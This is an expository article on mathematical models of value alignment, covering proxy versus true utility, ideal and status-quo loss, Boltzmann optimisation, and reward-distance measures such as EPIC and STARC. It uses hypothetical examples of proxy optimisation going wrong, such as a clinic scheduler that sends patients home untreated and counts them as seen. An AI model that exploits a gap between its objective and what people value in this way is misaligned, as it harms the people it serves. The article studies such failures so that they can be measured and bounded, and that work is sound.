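# Mathematical Models of Value Alignment: How the Match Between a Machine's Objective and Human Values Relates to Human Loss

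## What are the parts of a mathematical model of value alignment?

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people value. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so designers give the machine a stand-in, such as a score, a count of tests passed, or a model fitted to human ratings. A mathematical model of value alignment treats people's values and the stand-in as two separate functions over the same outcomes. It also describes how well the machine can pursue the stand-in, and uses all three to derive what people gain or lose.

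This worry predates the mathematical models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

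Economists call a similar problem between people the principal-agent problem. An owner (the principal) pays a manager (the agent) to act for her, but no contract can foresee every circumstance, and the manager does what the contract rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies these terms to a human principal who gives an AI agent an incomplete version of her own utility function to optimise. Unlike a manager, the AI agent in this model has no interests beyond the objective it received, so all the harm comes from what that objective leaves out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the effect of such omissions in an online discussion quoted in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*. He said that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.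 If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

### The common skeleton

Suppose a clinic hands its appointment book to a scheduling program, whose objective is to see as many patients as possible. Four schedules are open to it, with invented values:

| Schedule | True utility U | Proxy objective g |
|---|---|---|
| Open in the mornings only | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the present schedule (status quo) | 5 | 1 |
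| Fill cancelled slots from a waiting list | 9 | 2 |
| Halve the length of every visit | 6 | 3 |

Nearly every model of alignment has the parts needed for this table. The set of outcomes here is the four schedules. True utility, U, is the value of each outcome to the people concerned. The proxy objective, g, is the function the machine actually optimises. The feasible set contains the outcomes that resources and physics allow. A schedule with twice as many doctors might have a U of 20, but it is outside this set because the clinic cannot pay for it. A decision rule turns the proxy into a choice, and a capability parameter in the rule measures how well the machine can carry out that choice. The loss compares what people got with what they could have had.

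Models define these parts differently. For Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an outcome is a list of n numbers, one for each feature of the world that matters, and it is feasible if its cost stays within a budget and no feature falls below a fixed floor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, and they count the choice of data as part of the proxy. This choice matters, for example, for a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Hazards are rare in the data, so the car's training score falls only slightly if it handles one badly, and rises when it predicts ordinary trajectories on wide roads more exactly. The score can therefore improve while the driving gets worse. *Alignment via Generalization* also describes a case with no gap, in which the task is to prove a precisely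 stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, so the proxy and the true objective coincide.

### Two kinds of loss

A program that picks the option with the highest g will halve the visits, leaving people with a true utility of 6. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what it is compared with, and Neth defines two kinds of loss. Ideal loss, which other authors call regret, is the best attainable true utility minus the true utility the machine delivers, here 9 − 6 = 3. Status-quo loss is true utility before the machine acts minus true utility afterwards, here 5 − 6 = −1. The clinic's patients are better off than before, but three units short of what the same resources could have given them. Ideal loss is never smaller than status-quo loss, because the status quo is itself feasible and the best feasible option is at least as good.

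The clinic can use the ideal loss to judge how much a better objective would be worth. Neth shows that if finding and maximising true utility uses up c units, doing so is at least as good as running on the proxy exactly when c is no greater than the ideal loss, so the clinic could give up as many as three units to track patients' health. The clinic can use the status-quo loss to decide whether to switch the program on at all. A theorem that guarantees a positive ideal loss therefore does not establish that anyone ends up worse off than before, and readers need to check which loss a result is about.

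Status-quo loss, unlike ideal loss, depends on where people started. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so U = x + y, and resources limit them to non-negative values of x and y where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best point is x = y ≈ 3.32, with a utility of about 6.64. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25, y = 0, where utility is about 4.25, so the ideal loss is about 2.4. People who started at x = y = 3, with utility 6, would lose about 1.75, while people who started at x = y = 2, with utility 4, would gain about 0.25.

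Some models replace the status quo with a baseline that is easier to define. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use the best expected result of a policy that carries no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They picture this as the world before anyone deploys the AI. In their example of a coding agent for an energy grid, an agent that does nothing leaves the grid as the utility company's staff run it today.

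### What the size of a loss means

A true utility of 9 has meaning only relative to a chosen scale and zero point, because preferences don't determine either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences.

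In the clinic example, multiplying every true utility by 10 and adding 100 changes the ideal loss from 3 to 30 and the status-quo loss from −1 to −10. The added 100 cancels because a loss is a difference, but the factor of 10 remains, so "a loss of 3" has no meaning until the unit is defined. Any such change preserves the sign of each loss, the ratio between two losses, and a loss as a share of the distance from the worst outcome to the best. The ideal loss is a third of that distance on either scale. The share of the best attainable utility that people receive, however, changes from 6/9 (67%) to 160/190 (84%).

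A loss can therefore be called large or catastrophic only on a scale with fixed reference points. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) sets the worst imaginable outcome at 0 and the best at 1 in its simplest model, so a loss of 0.5 is half of everything at stake. Marklund and colleagues keep true reward between −1 and 1. Losses on such scales are bounded, so a theorem about unlimited loss has to assume a utility with no lower bound.

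A model that only ranks outcomes carries even less information. The ranking shows which of two certain outcomes is better, and so the sign of the loss between them, but it can't be used to compare averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares even chances of utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, with even chances of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. Any model in which the machine's behaviour is partly random needs utilities whose averages can be compared, and it is disputed whether human values have even that much structure.

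### Machines that act step by step

The clinic's program makes one choice, but many machines make thousands, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model of such a sequence is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no difference once the present state and action are known. A policy is a rule for choosing the machine's action in each state.

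To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each policy earns over time, giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, and a single reward of 1 twenty steps away is worth about 0.12.

An alignment model puts two reward functions on the same process. A policy's U is its expected return under the true reward, its g is its expected return under the proxy reward, and the definitions of both losses stay the same. *Measuring Value Alignment*, a 2023 paper, builds its measure on such a process by tracking how far people's values are satisfied from one state to the next. Marklund and colleagues don't model the individual steps. In their model, an environment maps a whole policy to a probability for each outcome, where an outcome can be everything the machine will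 ever observe.

### Four meanings of capability

More capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that greater capability makes the quality of the proxy matter more. To prove anything of the kind, a model needs a quantity that stands for capability. Four are in use:

- Optimisation power: how strongly the machine concentrates outcomes on those the proxy ranks highest.
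- The action set: what the machine is able to do.
- Information: what the machine knows about its environment.
- Output per resource: what a unit of capital or computing yields.

Optimisation power determines how reliably the machine reaches the options it ranks highest, without changing which options it has. Cross and colleagues define an optimiser generally as a function that takes a power k, a proxy objective and a starting distribution p over outcomes, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 it returns p unchanged. As k rises, the average proxy score never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability concentrates on outcomes whose proxy score is close to the maximum.

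A larger action set adds options, which can raise ideal loss without making anyone worse off. Suppose the clinic's program gains the ability to hire nurses, an option with U = 12 and g = 2.5. The program still halves the visits and people still get a utility of 6, but the best attainable utility rises from 9 to 12, so ideal loss doubles from 3 to 6. Suppose instead that the new ability is to send patients home untreated and count them as seen, with U = −20 and g = 4. The program does that, and status-quo loss rises from −1 to 25.

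Marklund and colleagues treat capability primarily as information. Their capable agent knows the environment and picks the policy that is best for the proxy there. Their example of an incapable agent is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there, doing nothing useful or harmful.

Economists model output per resource. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a critical level of alignment below which each additional AI agent consumes more in diverted resources than it adds in verified output. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) varies a related quantity, the amount of AI capacity that an economy installs. In one numerical example, competition leads owners to install 1 unit, while human welfare is highest at about 0.86. The paper also shows that extra capacity can raise welfare when the model has two sectors instead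 of one.

A result about one of these quantities does not apply to the others. For example, enlarging the action set can change the best attainable utility, but raising k cannot.

### The Boltzmann optimiser

The most common formula for optimisation power comes from statistical physics. The Boltzmann optimiser weights each outcome x by p(x) × exp(k g(x)) and divides by the sum of the weights, so the probabilities add up to 1. If p gives each of the clinic's four schedules a probability of 1/4 and k = 1, the weights, leaving out the common factor of 1/4, are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72, e² = 7.39 and e³ = 20.09. They sum to 31.19, so the shorter visits have a probability of 20.09/31.19, or 64%.

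| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings only | 0.250 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Present schedule | 0.250 | 0.087 | 0.000 |
| Waiting list | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.00005 |
| Shorter visits | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.99995 |
| Expected proxy score | 1.50 | 2.49 | 3.00 |
| Expected true utility | 5.00 | 6.43 | 6.00 |
| Ideal loss | 4.00 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| Status-quo loss | 0.00 | −1.43 | −1.00 |

The proxy score rises throughout as k increases. True utility rises and then falls slightly, which is called overoptimisation because further gains on the proxy lower true utility. At k = 1 the program mostly avoids the bad schedules and still gives almost a quarter of the probability to the waiting list, the best option for patients, but at k = 10 it gives the waiting list virtually none. This pattern depends on the invented numbers. If shorter visits were worth 10 to people instead of 6, the proxy would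 rank the schedules as people do, and true utility would rise at every k.

The standard measure of how far the machine has moved from its starting distribution is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum over outcomes of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when the two are the same, and infinite if P gives some chance to an outcome that Q rules out. It also depends on the direction of the move. Going from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time gives a divergence of 0.37, while going from the biased coin to the fair one gives 0.51. For the clinic, the divergence from p is 0 at k = 0, 0.44 at k = 1 and 1.386 at k = 10. The last value is almost exactly ln 4, the maximum, which the machine would reach if it became certain to choose one of four options that were equally likely at the start.

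Optimisation power and KL divergence are closely tied. Marklund and colleagues limit their agent by having it maximise λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a reference distribution over policies, and they call λ optimisation pressure. Engineers do something similar when they train a language model with a penalty for diverging from its pretrained version, which serves as the reference policy. At the maximum, moving a small amount of probability from one option to another cannot increase this objective, so λg(x) − ln(P(x)/p(x)) must be the same for every option. P(x) is therefore proportional to p(x) × exp(λ g(x)), which is the Boltzmann optimiser with k = λ.

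The value of k is meaningful only relative to the scale of the proxy. If every proxy score doubles, k = 5 has the same effect that k = 10 had before, so values of k from two models are comparable only if their proxies use the same unit. KL divergence does not have this problem because it depends only on the probabilities.

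## How can the degree of alignment be expressed as a number?

Calculating ideal loss or status-quo loss requires knowing what the machine will do. Designers would like to predict the loss before they switch the machine on, by comparing the proxy objective with true utility. A degree of alignment is a number that summarizes this comparison, and it is useful to the extent that it predicts the loss.

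### The angle between two sets of weights

The comparison is easiest when values are linear, meaning that each feature of the world adds to utility at a constant rate. Suppose people's utility from amounts x and y of two features is U = 2x + y, while the machine maximises a proxy, g = x + 2y. The proxy counts both features as good but swaps their weights. Drawn as arrows from the origin, the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) are about 37 degrees apart. The cosine of this angle is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths: (2×1 + 1×2)/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. A cosine of 1 means that the proxy ranks outcomes exactly as people do, and −1 means that it reverses their ranking. The cosine should not change when every proxy weight is doubled, because g and 2g rank outcomes identically. It doesn't, since doubling lengthens the arrow without turning it.

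Economists arrived at this measure while studying pay. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described measures of a worker's performance with two parameters, distortion and risk. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using the angle to measure distortion. They recount Baker's example of a school system that tests its pupils but does not pay teachers by the scores, because teachers would then teach to the test.

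*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) works through a version with two tasks, which *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) traces to a 1994 paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie. With the weights above, a worker who puts efforts a₁ and a₂ into the tasks contributes 2a₁ + a₂ to the firm, but the firm can measure only a₁ + 2a₂. Chance also affects both amounts, but averages out to zero. The firm pays a salary plus a bonus of b per measured unit, and effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². The worker raises each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = b and a₂ = 2b. The contribution is then 4b and the effort costs 2.5b², which leaves a surplus of 4b − 2.5b² for the worker and firm to share. The surplus peaks at 1.6, when b = 0.8. If the firm could pay for the contribution itself, the efforts would be 2 and 1, and the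 surplus would be 2.5.

In general, the best bonus rate is the length of the true arrow divided by the length of the measured one, times the cosine. The surplus is then the squared cosine times what a perfect measure would yield, here 0.64 × 2.5. In this example, a bonus above 1.6 makes the surplus negative, so a firm with a distorted measure does better with weak incentives. Risk lowers the best bonus further, because Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula adds the worker's dislike of risk, multiplied by the noise in pay, to the denominator. If that added term equals 5, the best bonus here halves to 0.4.

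Gibbons credits Baker with showing why a proxy's correlation with true value can be a misleading measure of alignment. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager paid on earnings has little reason to make investments that pay off only later. In an extreme case, the worker's contribution depends on one task alone and measured performance on another, and the same random shock affects both contribution and measured performance. The correlation is perfect as long as the worker's efforts stay fixed. But the cosine is 0, and a bonus for measured performance does not increase the contribution.

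### One angle, two feasible sets

Suppose a machine now chooses x and y directly and can reach any point within a distance k of the present situation, (0, 0). The feasible set is then a disc, and k measures capability as the size of the action set. The machine goes to the edge of the disc in the direction of its proxy weights, which gives people a true utility of about 1.79k. The best point lies on the edge in the direction of the true weights and gives them √5 k, or about 2.24k. The ideal loss is k times the length of the true weight vector times (1 − cosine), which here is about 0.45k.

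Both this loss and people's gain over the present situation grow with k. A tenfold increase in capability raises the ideal loss from 0.45 to 4.5 and the gain from 1.8 to 17.9. People end up below their starting point only when the cosine is negative, and in that case more capability makes them worse off.

A different feasible set gives a different answer for the same weights. Suppose x and y can't be negative and must sum to at most k, like two goods bought from one budget. The table compares the two sets at k = 10.

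| | Disc of radius 10 | Shared budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best point for people | (8.94, 4.47) | (10, 0) |
| Machine's choice | (4.47, 8.94) | (0, 10) |
| Best attainable true utility | 22.4 | 20 |
| True utility delivered | 17.9 | 10 |
| Ideal loss | 4.5 | 10 |
| Share of the attainable gain lost | 20% | 50% |

Human loss depends on the shape of the feasible set as well as on the angle between the proxy and true weights. On the disc, turning the proxy arrow slightly moves the machine's choice slightly. With the shared budget, the machine puts everything into whichever good has the larger proxy weight, so a small turn either changes nothing or moves the choice to the opposite corner. Proxy weights of (1, 1.01) have a cosine of 0.947 with the true weights, yet people lose half the attainable value. Proxy weights of (1, 0) leave out y and have a lower cosine, 0.894, but people lose nothing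 because the machine chooses the same corner they would.

The cosine also depends on the units of the features. If x is measured in units a tenth of the size, the true weights become (0.2, 1) and the proxy weights become (0.1, 2), and the cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Only the units have changed, so the ideal loss is the same. The formula for the disc no longer applies because the disc is an ellipse in the new units. Baker's model avoids this ambiguity because one unit of effort costs the same on either task, which fixes the units.

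### Different rewards, the same ranking of policies

For a machine that acts step by step, the weights are the rewards for each possible move. Comparing them directly also fails because two reward functions can differ on almost every move and still rank all policies identically.

In one example, a delivery robot can wait, walk between the depot and a halfway point, or walk from the halfway point to the customer, where its job ends. The designer gives it a reward of 10 for reaching the customer and 0 for any other move. A colleague thinks the robot also needs rewards along the way and writes a second reward function. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

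| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to halfway point | 0 | 2.5 |
| Halfway point to customer | 10 | 5 |
| Halfway point back to depot | 0 | −3.2 |
| Waiting one step at the depot | 0 | −0.2 |
| *Return from delivering directly* | 9 | 7 |
| *Return from waiting at the depot forever* | 0 | −2 |
| *Return from walking to and fro forever* | 0 | −2 |

The colleague used potential shaping, which assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each move. The potentials are 2 at the depot, 5 at the halfway point and 0 at the customer. The robot gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, so over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore falls by 2, and the ranking stays the same. The robot can't collect the 2.5 repeatedly, because it loses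 that gain when it walks back.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking, as does any change that leaves the average reward for each action in each state unchanged. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 5 either way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, call this second kind of change S′-redistribution. They cite a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

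Subtracting one reward function from another gives a poor measure of alignment. R and 100R can differ greatly but rank policies identically, while 0.01R and −0.01R differ only slightly but rank policies in opposite order.

An alternative is to train a machine on the proxy and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain how this can fail. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and the machine learns the ranking A, C, B. It goes to A in every test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. And if the machine does behave badly in a test, we can't tell from watching it whether the proxy is bad or the training failed.

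### EPIC: a correlation between standardised rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that needs no training, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step removes potential shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount. The formula subtracts the average reward for such moves, so the effect cancels, and the term for s′ does the same job there.

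The second step converts the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, measured over a sample of moves called the coverage distribution, into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Skalse and colleagues show that ρ is the cosine of an angle between the standardised rewards, provided both steps use the same distribution. EPIC is in effect the cosine measure with shaping removed. A cosine of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.32.

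In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that produce the same best route as long as every step goes where the machine intends. If the machine can slip, the best route under one of them includes a detour, with a penalty of 1, to stay clear of a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, so it reflects a difference that would not show up in a test without slipping.

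EPIC can still miss differences in places the sample rarely covers. The same paper includes a reward function called Mirage, designed for a maze. It is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When the sample came from random exploration, Mirage had a distance of 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a reward fitted to labelled examples (0.036). Machines trained on Mirage nevertheless averaged a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the fitted reward and −5.2 for the true reward. Mixing random and expert behaviour in the sample raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

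Gleave and colleagues also proved that if the machine follows the best policy for the proxy, its ideal loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ). D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, and K is large if the policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The loss therefore vanishes as D goes to zero, but at ordinary distances the bound can be too loose to help. With 9 states, 4 actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 324. If ‖R‖ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound at a distance of 0.01 is then about 518, although the expected returns of two policies can't differ by more than 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

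Skalse and colleagues identify a deeper weakness in EPIC. It removes shaping and scale but not S′-redistribution, so it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically, and a distance near zero to two rewards with opposite rankings. An example of the second error is a small reward and its negative, after adding to both a large component that averages to zero for every action. The shared component makes the two rewards correlate almost perfectly but has no effect on which policy is best, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The bound proved for EPIC still holds because ‖R‖ includes the large component, but it is no longer informative about the small range of returns that a policy can affect.

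EPIC has no lower bound on loss either. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have such a bound across all environments, since every proxy is harmless in a world where the next state is random whatever the machine does. EPIC's design leaves out how the environment works so that its results carry over to new environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on physically impossible moves as a result. The training data gave no guidance on these moves, so the resulting values are unreliable.

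### STARC: upper and lower bounds on regret

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions that Skalse and colleagues define for one environment at a time. Each distance first canonicalises the two rewards, replacing all versions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution with a single representative. It then divides each canonicalised reward by a measure of its size, such as the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and measures the distance between the normalised rewards.

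One way to canonicalise a reward is to fix any policy and calculate, for each action, the value of taking that action once and then following the policy, minus the value of following the policy from the start. For the delivery robot, let the fixed policy be to wait. Under the shaped reward, waiting forever is worth −2 at the depot, −5 at the halfway point and 0 at the customer. The calculation recovers the original rewards: the step from the depot to the halfway point becomes 2.5 + 0.9 × (−5) + 2 = 0, and the last step becomes 5 + 0 + 5 = 10.

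The geometry is the same as in the linear case. A policy's return is a weighted sum of features, where each feature is the discounted number of times the policy makes a particular move and its weight is the reward for that move. The counts that some policy can achieve form a feasible set with flat sides and corners. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards after projection onto this set.

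They prove a bound in each direction. J is a policy's expected return under the true reward, and d is the STARC distance between the true and proxy rewards. The constants A and B below are positive and depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards.

- **Upper bound:** if policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ on the proxy, then J(π₁) − J(π₂) is at most A × (max J − min J) × d.
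- **Lower bound:** there are always two policies for which π₂ does at least as well as π₁ on the proxy and J(π₁) − J(π₂) is at least B × (max J − min J) × d.

The upper bound covers both kinds of loss. It limits ideal loss when π₁ is the best policy for people and π₂ is the best for the proxy. It limits status-quo loss when π₁ is what happens now and π₂ is the policy of any machine that does at least as well on the proxy. If two standardised rewards never differ by more than d on any move, no policy's returns under them can differ by more than d/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can lower people's return by at most twice that amount. When normalisation uses the range of returns, A is 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 20% of the range, but at γ = 0.99 the limit is 200%, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed the full range.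 Machines that plan further ahead need closer proxies for the same guarantee.

The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which need not include the one the machine adopts. A large STARC distance therefore shows that some change the proxy permits would greatly reduce true utility, but not that the machine will make that change. On the disc of radius k, for example, the points (0.89k, −0.45k) and (−0.89k, 0.45k) both have a proxy score of zero, and moving from one to the other can reduce true utility by 60% of its range. A machine that fully maximises the proxy causes a loss of only 10% of that range. In the shared-budget example, the proxy that ignored y caused no ideal loss, despite its angle of 27 degrees.

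Any other distance with both kinds of bound must agree with STARC up to constant factors. In a summary also titled *STARC*, Skalse (2025) concludes that nobody can improve on these distances without giving up some of their desirable properties. This conclusion applies to this definition of regret, which the paper calls fairly strong. The paper suggests that a weaker definition might allow more permissive distances.

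Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, counting only the regret of optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same type of norm, and 0.873 for a STARC distance with a different norm. In a simulation of a robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated by sampling, the estimates ranked four reward functions in the expected order, but their sizes were not as expected. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although its actual distance is 0, while the exact opposite of the true reward had 1.71. Estimates like these can be used to rank proxies, but they are too coarse to use in the bounds.

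Both EPIC and STARC require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards learned by different methods is more likely to be right. This evidence is weaker if all the methods learned from the same people's mistaken ratings.

### Alignment between norms and values

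A separate line of work measures how well a set of rules serves a value such as equality or safety. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes the world as states connected by actions. A norm is a rule that changes what actions lead to, as an income tax changes the result of receiving a salary. For each move from one state to another, a number between −1 and 1 expresses how much a given person prefers the new state with respect to the value. The norm's degree of alignment is the average of these numbers over all moves on all paths possible under the norm.

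Their example is a repeated game in which two players gain 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The three norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The team sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. When one player always cooperated and the other acted at random, the progressive tax had the highest alignment with equality. The flat tax did no better than no tax, since it shrinks both players' totals in the same proportion. For a player who always cooperated and cared only about personal gain, no tax had the highest alignment and the progressive tax had the lowest.

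*Measuring Value Alignment* applies the idea to a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, so satisfaction does not change and the alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", satisfaction falls by 0.2 when the car becomes unsafe and by another 0.4 in an accident, and the average over the possible paths is about −0.22.

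A car that is always safe scores 0 because the measure tracks changes in satisfaction, not its level. A car that starts out unsafe and stays that way also scores 0. When the preference for a move is the new level of satisfaction minus the old one, the intermediate levels cancel, and a path's average is its total change divided by its number of steps. Suppose one norm raises satisfaction from 0.2 to 0.3 in ten steps, and another keeps it at 0.9 throughout. The first norm scores 0.01 and the second 0. If the best attainable level is 0.9 in both cases, the first norm scores higher but leaves people 0.6 below that level, while the second keeps them at it.

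The averaging also hides losses. An accident that lowers satisfaction by 0.6 over two steps gives an average of −0.3, but if 58 uneventful steps follow, the average is −0.01. Because all paths have equal weight, a one-in-a-million crash counts as much as an ordinary journey. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real moves are not equally likely and suggest weighting them by probability. Even then, the measure would not bound the loss, because it includes neither the best attainable outcome nor the objective that a machine optimises. It works better for comparing two norms from the same starting point over the same number of steps, where a higher score means a larger average improvement.

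### The measures side by side

Four more measures come from models explained in later sections. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the proxy and true utility differ. Mutual information is how much information an objective provides about what people value. In some models, the machine's objective mixes human payoff with something else, and the degree of alignment is the weight on human payoff. In others, it is the correlation between true and proxy rewards when the machine follows a reference policy, which is a known way of behaving.

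| Measure | What it holds fixed | Does it imply a bound on loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weight vectors | The features and their units | Only together with the shape of the feasible set; on a disc it gives the exact loss |
| EPIC distance | States, actions, discount factor and the sample of moves, but not how the environment responds | Upper bound for optimal policies, in proportion to the size of the true reward; no lower bound |
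| STARC distance | One environment, including how it responds to actions | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, as a share of the range of returns |
| Norm-based alignment degree | The norms, the starting point and the weight of each path | No |
| Disagreement rate | The distribution of cases | Not by itself |
| Mutual information | The range of values people might have and how likely each is | Only with further assumptions about the environment |
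| Weight on human payoff | The other part of the machine's objective | Only within a full model of what the machine can do |
| Correlation under a reference policy | The reference policy | Only with a limit on how far the machine departs from that policy |

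## Does an objective close to human values guarantee a small loss?

A proxy objective guarantees a small loss if it is close to true utility at every outcome the machine could bring about. Suppose the proxy score and true utility U never differ by more than e at these outcomes. Let x* be the best feasible outcome for people and x̂ the outcome with the highest proxy score, which the machine chooses. The proxy score of x* is at least U(x*) − e, and the proxy score of x̂ is at least as high. True utility at x̂ is at most e below its proxy score, so U(x̂) is at least U(x*) − 2e. The ideal loss is therefore at most 2e.

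The factor of 2 is necessary. If two outcomes are truly worth 1 and 0.8 and the proxy values both at 0.9, then e is 0.1, and a machine that chooses the worse one loses 0.2, or 2e.

When there are only a few options, the loss can be smaller than the bound. In the clinic example, the waiting list is worth 9 to people and the next best schedule is worth 6, so a machine whose proxy is less than 1.5 away from true utility for every schedule would pick the waiting list and lose nothing. The clinic's actual proxy, the number of patients seen, is not that close. Rescaling a proxy doesn't change the machine's choices, so the fair comparison is with the rescaled version that fits best. This is 2g + 2.5, which gives the four schedules 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, while their true utilities are 0, 5, 9 and 6. The largest error is 2.5, so the bound allows a loss of 5, but the actual loss is 3.

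Capability does not appear in the bound. A machine that gets within d of the highest proxy score has an ideal loss of at most 2e + d, and any change from the status quo that doesn't lower the proxy score reduces true utility by at most 2e. Greater capability can break the guarantee only by letting the machine reach outcomes where the proxy is less accurate. When the clinic's program gained the ability to send patients home untreated and count them as seen, that option scored 10.5 on the rescaled proxy but had a true utility of −20, so e rose from 2.5 to 30.5.

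For a machine that acts step by step, the same argument applies to whole policies. If the true and proxy rewards differ by at most e at every step, a policy's true and proxy returns differ by at most e/(1 − γ), as in the upper bound for STARC distances, so the ideal loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). A machine that can stay forever in either of two rooms, with true rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step and a proxy reward of 0.9 in both, may choose the worse room and lose 0.2 at every step. At γ = 0.9 the total loss is 2, which equals the bound.

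### Closeness on average

Designers cannot check a proxy at every outcome, so they test it on a sample to estimate how often it is wrong, or how wrong it is on average. A random sample is drawn without regard to proxy scores, but an optimiser picks the outcome with the highest score, which is more likely to be one that the proxy overrates. Suppose a proxy is exact at 999 of 1,000 outcomes but gives the worst outcome the top score. If scores run from 0 to 1, its average error is at most 0.001, but the optimiser still chooses the worst outcome.

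Cross and colleagues prove theorems about this failure. They call a proxy catastrophic if expected true utility tends to its lowest value over all states as optimisation power grows without limit. This must happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state some chance. A milder version requires only that the limit be no higher than a threshold η. If the best state is worth 0.9 and η is 0.3, the ideal loss in the limit is at least 0.6. "Catastrophic" is relative to the states in the model, so if the only states are worth 0.8 and 0.7, a proxy that leads to 0.7 is catastrophic.

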